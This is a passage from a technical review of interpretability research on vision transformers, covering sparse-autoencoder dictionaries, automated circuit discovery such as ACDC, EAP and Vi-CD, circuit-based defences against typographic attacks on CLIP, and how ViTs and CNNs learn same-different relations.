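| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The [CLS] result is a weak test of the substitute MLPs. Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP depends little on what its MLPs add directly to [CLS], so even a poor substitute would do little damage there. Replacing the MLPs for all tokens is a stronger test, because errors then build up from layer to layer. The loss is much smaller in the model with smaller patches. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that each of its tokens contains less information and is easier to approximate.

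Layers 7 to 9 of ViT-B/32 were the hardest to reconstruct. The researchers left the attention heads unchanged throughout and list adding them to the decomposition as future work.

### Whether the features belong to the model

All these circuits depend on a dictionary that someone trained after the fact. The features might reflect the SAE as much as the ViT.

Reconstruction error is the most visible problem. The error of layer 2 contributes to the circuit for a feature that detects the left side of an object. In the apple circuit, errors seem to play a significant part between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9. Including errors as nodes reveals contributions that a circuit made only of features would hide, but any path through an error node still contains an unexplained step.

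The dictionary also depends on its settings. In work on the residual replacement model, researchers tried a range of dictionary sizes and values of $k$, and fitted a formula that explained at least 99% of the variation in reconstruction error. The formula helps in choosing settings, but it predicts only the error, not whether the features are the right ones.

A bigger dictionary doesn't always help either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. On COCO, a varied photograph dataset, larger dictionaries reconstructed test images better. On CUB, which contains only birds, two of the SAE types got worse as their dictionaries grew. Overfitting to the narrow dataset is one possible explanation.

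The most serious doubt about SAEs is that training one twice can produce two different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the same DINOv2 activations and changed only the random seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which was still only 0.54 for TopK SAEs.

Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that about half of the concepts reappear in a second training run. An average near 0.5 could also arise if every feature shifted by about 60 degrees. Either way, the graffiti feature found in a model may partly be a product of one training run.

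Their solution limits where features can point. They first summarise the activations with 32,000 typical examples, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then build the dictionary as

$$D=WC+\Lambda .$$

Each row of $W$ contains positive weights that add up to one, so each feature is a weighted average of the typical examples. The small correction $\Lambda$ lets a feature differ slightly from that average. Stability rose from 0.54 to 0.93, while the share of variance explained stayed at about 89%.

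This is a large improvement with almost no drawback, but some of it may come from how the method initializes its features. The published pseudocode initializes each feature at one of the typical examples, so two runs that use the same examples start with the same dictionary. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence that the features belong to the model.

Causal tests are another way to address these doubts. Disabling the graffiti feature changed the ViT's behaviour as expected from the feature's label, and this holds even if another SAE would have divided the same information differently. So a feature can be useful for explaining and editing a model without being one of its basic units. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* is similarly cautious, treating SAE features only as candidates.

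### Dictionaries for CNNs and ViTs

Fel and colleagues also trained the same kinds of SAE separately on two CNNs, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and on several ViTs. Their results are a better basis for comparing CNNs with ViTs than studies that use a different method for each architecture.

In one test, they check whether the dictionary contains the directions that the classifier uses. For each class, they find the feature most similar to the class's row in the output matrix, then average the similarities across classes. In the other test, they make collages of four objects from a known set and train a dictionary with as many features as the set has objects. For each object, they then check how accurately the best single feature indicates whether it is present.

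| Network | Class directions: TopK | Class directions: archetypal | Objects: TopK | Objects: archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.56 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 81.5% | 96.0% |
| Supervised ViT | 0.29 | 0.50 | 83.3% | 95.9% |

The class-direction scores are for the largest dictionaries, which have about 32,000 features. "Archetypal" means the version with the small correction. The choice of SAE matters much more than the architecture. With ordinary TopK SAEs, the ViT scores between the two CNNs on class directions and slightly better than ResNet-50 on separating objects.

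With archetypal SAEs, both CNNs score higher than the ViT on alignment with class directions. This may reflect which outputs each model uses to classify more than how interpretable its features are. A ViT that classifies from [CLS] doesn't use its final patch tokens, so they don't have to align with the class directions, whereas a CNN's final positions do.

The object scores should also be compared with a baseline. If a set contains 20 objects and each collage shows four, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time. For the smallest sets, which have nine objects, it is right 56% of the time. The 82% score therefore overstates how well the ordinary SAEs find objects in both architectures.

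Separate dictionaries can't show whether two networks share a given feature. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for three models: DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, a model trained on captions like CLIP. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the method encodes the activations $A^{(i)}$ of one randomly chosen model and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three from the result:

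$$\mathcal L=\sum_j\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert .$$

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. For roughly the 100 most important features in each model, 50–80% of activations occurred on the same patches in all three. The shared features include ones for curves, colours, dog faces and bolts. Features active only in DINOv2 respond to converging lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues link these features to DINOv2's training on different crops of the same image.

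Translating between models does not guarantee that their features match. One encoder could represent a zebra with feature 7 and another with features 8 and 9, and the decoders could learn to reconstruct the zebra from either. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested translation and feature matching separately and found that training for one doesn't reliably produce the other. Their SAE adds a penalty when two models give the same image different codes, and it matched or beat universal SAEs on the universal SAEs' own measures. The activations that coincide in Thasarathan and colleagues' study are therefore better evidence of shared features than the shared dictionary is.

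All three models in that dictionary are transformers. Adding ResNet-50 would require matching its 7×7 grid of positions to the ViTs' patches, but it would directly test which features CNNs and ViTs share. Adding a ResNet trained with DINO's method could help show whether features for perspective depend on attention or come from the training method.

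## Circuits among attention heads and MLP layers

The feature circuits of the residual replacement model skip the attention layers, so they cannot show which head carried a piece of information. Researchers who study language models usually build circuits from the model's own parts instead, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. This method requires no trained dictionary, but it does not describe what each node represents.

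### Patching an edge

Because all the attention heads and MLPs share one residual stream, each component connects directly to every later one, not only to those in the next layer. A researcher can change what one component receives from another while keeping its other inputs fixed.

Testing an edge takes two inputs that differ only in the property under study. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" (the clean input) and "The key on the cabinet" (the corrupted input). A language model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". The probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs measures how well the model does the task.

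Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, can go in either direction, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of corrupting edge $E$ as

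$$\big|\,L(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(E=e_{\text{corr}}))-L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\big| ,$$

where $L$ is the metric and "do" means that the researcher overwrites the activation. If the preference for plural verbs is 0.6 in the clean run and 0.1 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

### From one edge to a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works back towards the input:

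1. Replace one edge into the current node with its corrupted value.
2. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
3. After testing every edge into the node, move on to the next node.

In one task, the language model GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. However, the algorithm is sensitive to how one corrupts the input. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly with corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

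ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the metric at the clean input, so it is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant. On one small model, the estimates correlated weakly with the true effects ($R^2=0.27$). Averaged over three tasks, EAP still recovered hand-traced circuits better than Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) did.

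Hanna and colleagues address the case where the slope at the clean input is zero. Suppose the metric rises with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric by 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over $m$ inputs blended from the corrupted input $x'$ and the clean input $x$:

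$$(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\big)}{\partial e} .$$

With $m=5$ and an activation that changes in equal steps, the five values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. The estimate is still inaccurate, but it no longer misses the edge.

Hanna and colleagues check a finished circuit by running the model on clean inputs, corrupting every edge outside the circuit, and measuring how much of the original performance remains. They found that a circuit can share most of its nodes with a known circuit and still fail this test.

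### Why images are harder

Swapping "keys" for "key" changes one word and leaves a natural sentence, but a zebra can cover dozens of patches, and no standard replacement for them produces the same scene without the zebra. Joseph also notes that in most language models a later word cannot influence an earlier one, which rules out many routes for information in advance, whereas all patches in a ViT can influence each other, so it is less clear which way information flows.

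*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupts images by adding enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. This removes everything about the image at once, so a circuit for zebras would be mixed up with circuits for grass and sky. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also gives tentative evidence that some forms of corruption make models behave abnormally, which would make the results unreliable.

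Vision also has few tasks with a rule that anyone can state. A researcher can define "a later year than 1517" and check whether a circuit computes it, but nobody can write down the rule for recognising a zebra, so researchers mainly check whether a zebra circuit gives the right answer.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, argues that activation patching applies to ViT heads with minimal modification. This is true for testing one head on a pair of images. Joseph, for example, found that patching the [CLS] output of a single head in layer 11 switched a ViT's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. Finding a circuit for a whole class also requires a good corrupted version of every image and a decision about whether each edge belongs in the circuit.

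### Vi-CD

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to images in a method called Vi-CD, which they published in April 2026. To find a circuit for "zebra", they proceed as follows:

1. Collect 128 zebra photographs that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the zebra and letting an image generator fill the gap with plausible background (inpainting).
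3. Replace one edge's contribution with its value from the corrupted copies.
4. If the score for "zebra" changes by less than a threshold, leave the edge corrupted. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the remaining edges.

At any stage, node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $r_u$ is what node $u$ writes, $x$ is the photograph, $\tilde x$ is its corrupted copy, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges still in the circuit and 0 for the others. The researchers set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of the model's performance.

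To make the search feasible, all the heads in a layer share one input node, which reduces the number of edges, though each head still has its own output. In a model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, with layers numbered from 0, layer $\ell$ comes after the model's input and $13\ell$ heads and MLPs, so its shared node has $1+13\ell$ incoming edges. The 12 shared nodes have 870 incoming edges in total. The MLPs have 1,014 in total because they also receive edges from the heads in their own layer, and the output has 157.

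| How heads receive their input | Edges (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value inputs for each head | 32,491 |
| One input for each head | 11,611 |
| One input shared by all the heads in a layer | 2,041 |

The first total matches the published count for GPT-2 Small, which has the same number of layers and heads. The other two are calculated from the edge types that Żukowska and colleagues list, but their paper doesn't report them. Żukowska and colleagues say the saving is roughly a factor of the number of heads, but that applies only to edges into attention layers. The whole graph is 5.7 times smaller than it would be with one input per head.

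An edge into the shared node reaches all 12 heads, so the circuit doesn't show which heads use the information. It also doesn't show whether a head uses the information to decide where to attend or copies it to another token.

### Small circuits with high accuracy

On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 of the 2,041. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD also did best on OpenCLIP.

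The gradient methods may be weaker here than they have to be, since the gradient correction that improved the residual replacement model's circuits might also help EAP-IG. Vi-CD also has the advantage of testing each edge with the earlier removals in place, while EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model. Vi-CD's testing takes a lot of compute, because one test per edge on 128 images requires about 261,000 image passes for a single circuit.

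When Vi-CD keeps fewer than 10% of the edges, the rest still carry activations from the inpainted picture, including its grass and sky, so the result does not show that the model could run on the kept edges alone. The circuit explains the difference between a scene with a zebra and the same scene without one. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for objects and not for backgrounds. But if a ViT recognises boats partly by the water around them, Vi-CD would miss that cue, because the water appears in both pictures and edges that carry only water drop out.

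Circuits for related classes share more edges, as measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlaps most with those for other dogs, especially Cardigan corgis, and the circuit for revolvers overlaps most with those for rifles. Merging the circuits for two classes produced a circuit that could tell the classes apart without further training.

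### Typographic attacks

The same search can find the edges that a typographic attack uses. The photograph with added text is the clean input and the original photograph is the corrupted one, so the circuit contains whatever the text changes. Żukowska and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 for 13 words that often fooled the model.

They then weakened the attack by steering. For each component $j$ in the circuit and each patch $p$, they averaged the difference between activations with and without text to get a direction $v_{j,p}$. When the model runs, they subtract part of the component's output $h_p$ along that direction:

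$$h_p-\alpha\,\max(0,c_p)\,v_{j,p},\qquad c_p=\frac{h_p\cdot v_{j,p}}{\lVert v_{j,p}\rVert^2+\varepsilon} .$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reduction, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $v$ has length 1 and the output has a component of 4 along it, $\alpha=0.5$ reduces that component to 2. An output that points away from the text direction is unchanged.

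The table gives results before and after steering.

| Kind of text | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% / 2.8% | 57.0% / 55.8% | 34.7% / 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% / 1.6% | 57.1% / 55.7% | 34.7% / 49.1% |
| Words along the border (bezel) | 39.5% / 3.1% | 57.1% / 49.9% | 34.4% / 45.0% |

Because the researchers chose $\alpha$ to cut attack success by about 90%, the loss of clean accuracy is the more informative result. It is only 1.2 points for large text but 7.2 points for bezel text.

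Despite its label, the bezel row may show how well a circuit found with bezel text transfers to large-text attacks. Success rates before steering are almost identical in all three rows, but the paper's separate measurements of the same attacks differ widely. The word "consomme" fooled the model in 19.6% of images as large text, 56.2% as small text and 41.3% as bezel text, yet its starting rate in the steering results is about 19% for all three. These figures would fit if the researchers found a different circuit for each attack but tested all three circuits on large text.

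Steering random edges reduced attack success much less than steering the circuits did, which supports the claim that the circuits are specific. In a second experiment with a similar control, Żukowska and colleagues steered with circuits for three weapons on a test where captions containing danger words compete with the correct caption for an image. The model retrieved a manipulated caption 11.7% of the time without steering, about 5% with the weapon circuits and about 9% with random edges. Part of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing the model, regardless of which edges are steered.

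The steering results show that Vi-CD found components that matter to the attack, but they are weaker evidence about individual edges and can't confirm each one. As described, steering changes a component's output, which also reaches components outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing circuits in language models, one that keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component and one that keeps only the selected edges. The first made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

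Steering only the early layers was enough to reduce attack success, although Hufe and colleagues found the heads that carry text to [CLS] only in the second half of OpenCLIP. Both results can hold if patch tokens encode the text early and later heads move it to [CLS], since steering changes patch tokens while Dyslexify changes only what heads write to [CLS]. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* also uses circuits of sparse features to show that written text follows a separate path through the network.

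### One class, many circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of 200 edges each would share between 150 and 178. Pooled over ten classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. Edges from attention heads, the only parts of a ViT that move information between patches, were the least stable.

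Redundancy could produce this result. Suppose two heads both detect stripes, and either one is enough for the model to predict "zebra". The algorithm can remove whichever head it tests first, because the other still works, but then it has to keep the second. A small change in the images can switch which head it keeps, and neither circuit shows that the model has two routes. The researchers prefer this explanation and suggest thinking of a distribution over circuits instead of a single correct one.

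Makou and colleagues have the best evidence that circuits that look different can do the same job, though only in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for copying a word from earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. A similar transfer test on a ViT could show whether two different circuits for recognising zebras work equally well on the images used to find the other.

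Anani and colleagues address instability by keeping only the components that remain in the circuit when random examples are repeatedly deleted. Their certified circuits made large gains in ResNets, but on ViT-B/16 certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two points. In that model they certified only the 9,216 output channels of the MLPs, not attention heads or edges. They certified edges only in GPT-2 Small, where the circuits matched EAP-IG's accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

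Extending the guarantee to Vi-CD would be difficult, partly because certification normally takes 1,000 runs of the discovery algorithm. Anani and colleagues reduced the computation in their ResNet tests by computing each image's scores once and reusing them. Vi-CD can't reuse scores this way because its decision about an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. Redundancy is also a problem. If each of the two stripe-detecting heads appears in half of the runs, neither reaches a threshold of 95%, so the certified circuit is stable but omits both, even though the model needs at least one of them.

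### What an edge leaves out

An edge in a circuit shows that changing what one component sends to another affects the model's output, but not what that information represents, such as stripes, legs or the outline of an ear. Researchers have to find that out separately, for example with sparse features.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, train a separate sparse encoder on each attention head's output and look for features that respond to written text. The images that activate such a feature tend to look different from each other, because they share only the text. The researchers also use gradients to score how much a feature depends on the patches where they have added text.

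Liu and colleagues then shift the attention of the text-reading heads from the patches to [CLS]. In one version, they do this only when a head writes an unusually large vector to [CLS] compared with its average on text-free images. Across five CLIP models and four tests, the basic method improved accuracy on attacked images by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. The method identifies what information the heads carry, but not the circuit edges through which the text information reaches them.

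Vi-CD's edges also don't distinguish between positions in the image. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that standard methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position. They extended EAP to distinguish positions in text and found circuits with a better balance between size and faithfulness. To handle sentences of different lengths, they group words that play the same role, such as the subject. Images would need a similar grouping by object part, because the zebra's head falls in different patches in different images. Without it, each of the 1,884 edges that don't lead to the output would split into 197, one per position, for a total of about 371,000.

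A Vi-CD edge records only whether a connection is in the circuit, while InceptionV1's weights also show position and sign. The edge also joins much larger units. An edge between two MLPs in ViT-Base connects 3,072 neurons to another 3,072, so keeping 10% of such edges isn't comparable to the 5.0% of connections that the median AlexNet circuit needed.

The ViT's one advantage over a ResNet is that its residual stream is a plain sum, so a researcher can directly patch the connection between, for example, a head in layer 2 and an MLP in layer 9. Vi-CD can therefore automatically trace the circuit for a whole class from input to output, but researchers still have to work out what the circuit detects, such as whether a zebra circuit requires the stripes to be on the legs.

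## Recovering an algorithm for relations between objects

Researchers can state a rule for judging whether two objects are the same, but not for recognising a zebra. The rule is to find the properties of each object, compare them, and answer "same" only if they all match. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested whether ViTs follow this rule.

### Two tasks with a known rule

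In the identity discrimination task, an image shows two objects on a white background, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The model must answer "same" if both shape and colour match. Every pixel's colour varies slightly at random, so comparing single pixels does not solve the task.

Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) uses two pairs of objects. The model has to judge whether the objects in each pair match, then answer "same" if the two judgements agree. A pair of red stars and a pair of blue crosses therefore count as "same", and so do two mismatched pairs. Children under six struggle with this kind of task.

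The researchers fine-tuned six base-sized ViTs, five with different kinds of pretraining and one with none, on 6,400 images per task, letting all the weights change. They also tested the discrimination models, without further training, on realistic computer-generated scenes of objects on a table. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Discrimination | RMTS | Discrimination, realistic scenes |
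|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

### Attention within objects, then between them

Each object fits exactly inside a block of four patches, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to which object. For every attention head, they measured how much of the attention from an object's tokens went to that same object, to the other object and to the background.

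In CLIP's first six layers, most heads attended within objects, with a peak at layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6 in discrimination and layer 5 in RMTS. In RMTS, attention between the two pairs peaked later still. This is the order the rule requires. DINOv2 followed the same order in RMTS but compared objects later, at layer 8, and pairs in the last layer. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels showed the two stages only loosely.

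The MAE and DINO models mixed both kinds of attention throughout, yet MAE reached 98.0% on discrimination and 93.4% on RMTS. There must be another way to solve these tasks, which nobody has identified. DINOv2 also showed two stages on the realistic scenes, where it performed at chance. The two-stage attention pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy.

### Swapping a colour or a shape

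To find out what the object tokens hold, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a token. DAS learns a rotation $R$ of the token's coordinates and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. It then combines a token $h$ from one image with a token $h'$ from another:

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot Rh+m\odot Rh'\big].$$

Suppose an image shows a red star and a blue star, so the right answer is "different". The researchers copy the colour part of a blue object's representation from a second image into the red star's representation. If the mask has isolated colour, the model should answer "same", as it would for two blue stars. The right answer for the second image is also "different", so copying that image's answer couldn't produce the change to "same".

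The swaps worked in CLIP's early layers, for both colour and shape and in both tasks. CLIP therefore holds the two properties in separate parts of its tokens and uses them to reach its answer. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps did no better than chance, presumably because CLIP had already made the comparison. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the other models separated the properties less well.

Because DAS trains the swap to succeed, it may find a part of the token that the model doesn't normally use. As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the second image, and this did no better than chance. They also shuffled the object's four patches while training the swap, so each patch had to supply information about the whole object. A patch shows only a quarter of a star, so attention must already have brought in information about the rest of the shape.

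A general comparison should also work for colours that the model has never encountered. To test this, the researchers wrote the same invented vector into the colour part of two objects with different colours, which should turn "different" into "same". They did the same for shape, and the reverse for matching objects. Sums of two real vectors worked best, averages worked somewhat, and random noise never worked. So the comparison is not a memorised list of objects, but it does need inputs that resemble real ones. The failure with noise is hard to interpret, because the noise may have damaged the object's representation in other ways. The researchers also wrote the same noise vector into all four patches, whereas the sums kept the differences between patches.

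### A direction for "same"

In RMTS, the model has to classify each pair as "same" or "different" before it can compare the results, so researchers can look for this intermediate step. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to read this classification from a pair's tokens. Each probe gives one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair should reverse the model's final answer.

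In CLIP, this worked reliably at layer 5, where attention within pairs peaks. Adding "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect, as expected. In deeper layers, the probe still read the judgement almost perfectly, but adding the direction no longer changed the answer, so the model had apparently stopped using the information in that form.

The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the ViTs pretrained with ImageNet labels, DINO or MAE. Those three still solved 88–93% of the RMTS images, so they probably don't represent "same" as a single direction that applies to all objects.

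### Tracing failures to a stage

ViTs without pretraining did poorly on both tasks, so the researchers tried to repair each stage separately with an extra training objective. One objective trains an early layer to hold shape and colour in separate halves of a token. The other trains some layers to attend within objects and later layers to attend between them. In these runs, each shape appeared in only two colours during training. Each cell below gives accuracy on familiar combinations, then on new ones.

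| Extra objective | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% / 76.0% | 50.1% / 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% / 86.1% | 54.4% / 54.1% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% / 92.3% | 50.1% / 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% / 77.4% |

RMTS requires both repairs, which supports the view that a model can fail at either stage. On discrimination, either repair is enough, so the result can't show which stage failed. The attention objective also covers both stages. When the researchers tested its parts on RMTS, removing the reward for attention within objects lowered accuracy by only about four points. Removing either the reward for comparing the objects in a pair or the objective for shape and colour reduced accuracy to chance.

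### Toy images and fine-tuning

The experiments depend on objects that fill whole patches against a blank background, because the researchers have to know which tokens to swap. Ordinary photographs don't meet either condition. With CLIP, attention peaked at the same layers on the realistic scenes, which is encouraging, but this extends only the attention analysis, not the evidence from interventions.

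A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning may have created the algorithm. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the output of an unmodified CLIP ViT. Its same-different judgments were 82–100% accurate for new objects of a familiar kind, but averaged only 53–64% for other kinds. Pretraining seems to supply useful features, while the general ability to compare objects seems to develop mostly during fine-tuning. The two-stage account is therefore good evidence of what a ViT can learn, but much weaker evidence of how CLIP processes ordinary photographs.

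### Relations in a larger model

Models that answer questions about images process them in a similar order. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed such models two images that share a pattern, such as small–large–small, then had them choose between an image with the same pattern but new objects and one with familiar objects in a different pattern. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B, representations were most similar for images with the same objects, but from about 30% of the way through the network, they were most similar for images with the same pattern.

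When Minegishi and colleagues set the three most important heads for the pattern to zero in Gemma-4-26B, the model went from choosing the matching pattern 100% of the time to 50%, which is chance. Accuracy returned to 100% when they asked the altered model to reason step by step, so it could still process the images. But they found these heads at the position where the model produces its answer. The heads appear to belong to the language model, so this result doesn't explain how an image encoder compares objects.

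### Circuits for abstract concepts

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* proposes that a ViT recognises concepts with no direct visual form, such as "angry", through concrete stand-ins like fire or an upset face. This task has no exact rule, but the proposal predicts an order of steps.

The researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts and traced circuits in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 for 3,000 of the icons, replacing the models' MLPs with the sparse features of transcoders. A language model listed the concrete things visible in each icon, and the researchers labelled each feature with the things whose presence best matched its activity.

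To trace a circuit, they give the score for "angry" a value of 1 and divide it among earlier features in proportion to their positive contributions $A_{s\to t}$:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s)=\sum_t\frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\,\mathrm{MF}(t).$$

If a fire feature contributes 3 and a pink feature 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. Features that count against "angry" are left out.

In OpenCLIP, features for colours and simple shapes dominated every layer, while those for objects and abstract ideas became gradually more common with depth. Three people then judged strong links between a concrete feature and a concept. Where a majority agreed, 74.6% of the links showed a specific relation between the feature and the concept, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. The links were only weakly correlated with how often the words appeared together in training captions (about 0.07 on average).

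Adding strong noise to the circuit's features cut the probability of the right concept by a factor of roughly 4 to 30, depending on how much of the circuit was disturbed. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit changed that probability by less than 1%. This control, as described, didn't match the features' layers, and noise added in earlier layers has more opportunity to spread. But the difference is probably too large for the layer mismatch alone to explain.

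Although the circuits are necessary for recognising the concept, they are far from sufficient, so they don't amount to an algorithm that could run without the other features. When the researchers removed all the other features, the score stayed close to its level with every feature removed. Restoring the most active 4% of those other features brought it back to 98% of normal, whereas with random circuits of the same size it stayed below 25%. That 4% would be most of the active features, because about 95% of the transcoders' 589,824 features are inactive on any one image. A typical circuit has only about 160 features.

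### CNNs on the same tasks

*The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes early work by Puebla and Bowers in which CNNs judged sameness well only on images similar to those in their training set.

Tartaglini and colleagues compared CNNs with ViTs by training each model on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographed objects) and testing it on new objects of all four kinds. The table averages their published scores over the four training sets.

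| Pretraining | Model | New objects, familiar kind | New objects, unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 (CNN) | 70.5% | 60.5% |
| None | ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (CNN) | 88.4% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S (ViT) | 92.7% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet, larger version | ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 94.3% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, larger version | ViT-B/16 | 98.1% | 63.8% |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 (CNN) | 97.6% | 79.3% |
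| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 99.8% | 80.2% |

The CLIP ViT achieved the best result, averaging 97.8% on the other three kinds of object after training on squiggles. The best CLIP ResNet, trained on handwritten characters, averaged 88.9%. CLIP ViTs were also the only models that consistently performed well on realistic scenes. But the ResNet generalised better than the ViT after training on handwritten characters or coloured shapes, so the two are almost level on average. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage mainly to architecture. Their results support this for familiar kinds of object, but only weakly for unfamiliar ones.

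Even the best ViT had not learned to recognize exact sameness. When the "different" images showed an object beside its mirror image, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and to about 52% on characters and photographed objects. The researchers suggest that the model checks whether two objects are similar enough, rather than identical.

Changing the training method can help a CNN a great deal. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small CNNs on ten kinds of shape. With ordinary training, they mostly performed at chance. The researchers then used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights $\theta$ that work well after a short round of training on a few examples:

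$$\min_\theta\sum_t L_t\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_t(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_t$ is the error on shapes of kind $t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. A CNN with six convolutional layers then reached about 95% or more on seven of the ten kinds, even though the researchers left each kind out of training when they tested it. If the test followed the training format, the network first received four to ten labelled examples of the new shapes, while Tartaglini and colleagues' models received none. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, but they show that convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning the relation.

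All these CNN studies measured behaviour. None of them recovered the mechanism by which a CNN compares two objects.

### Whether attention helps

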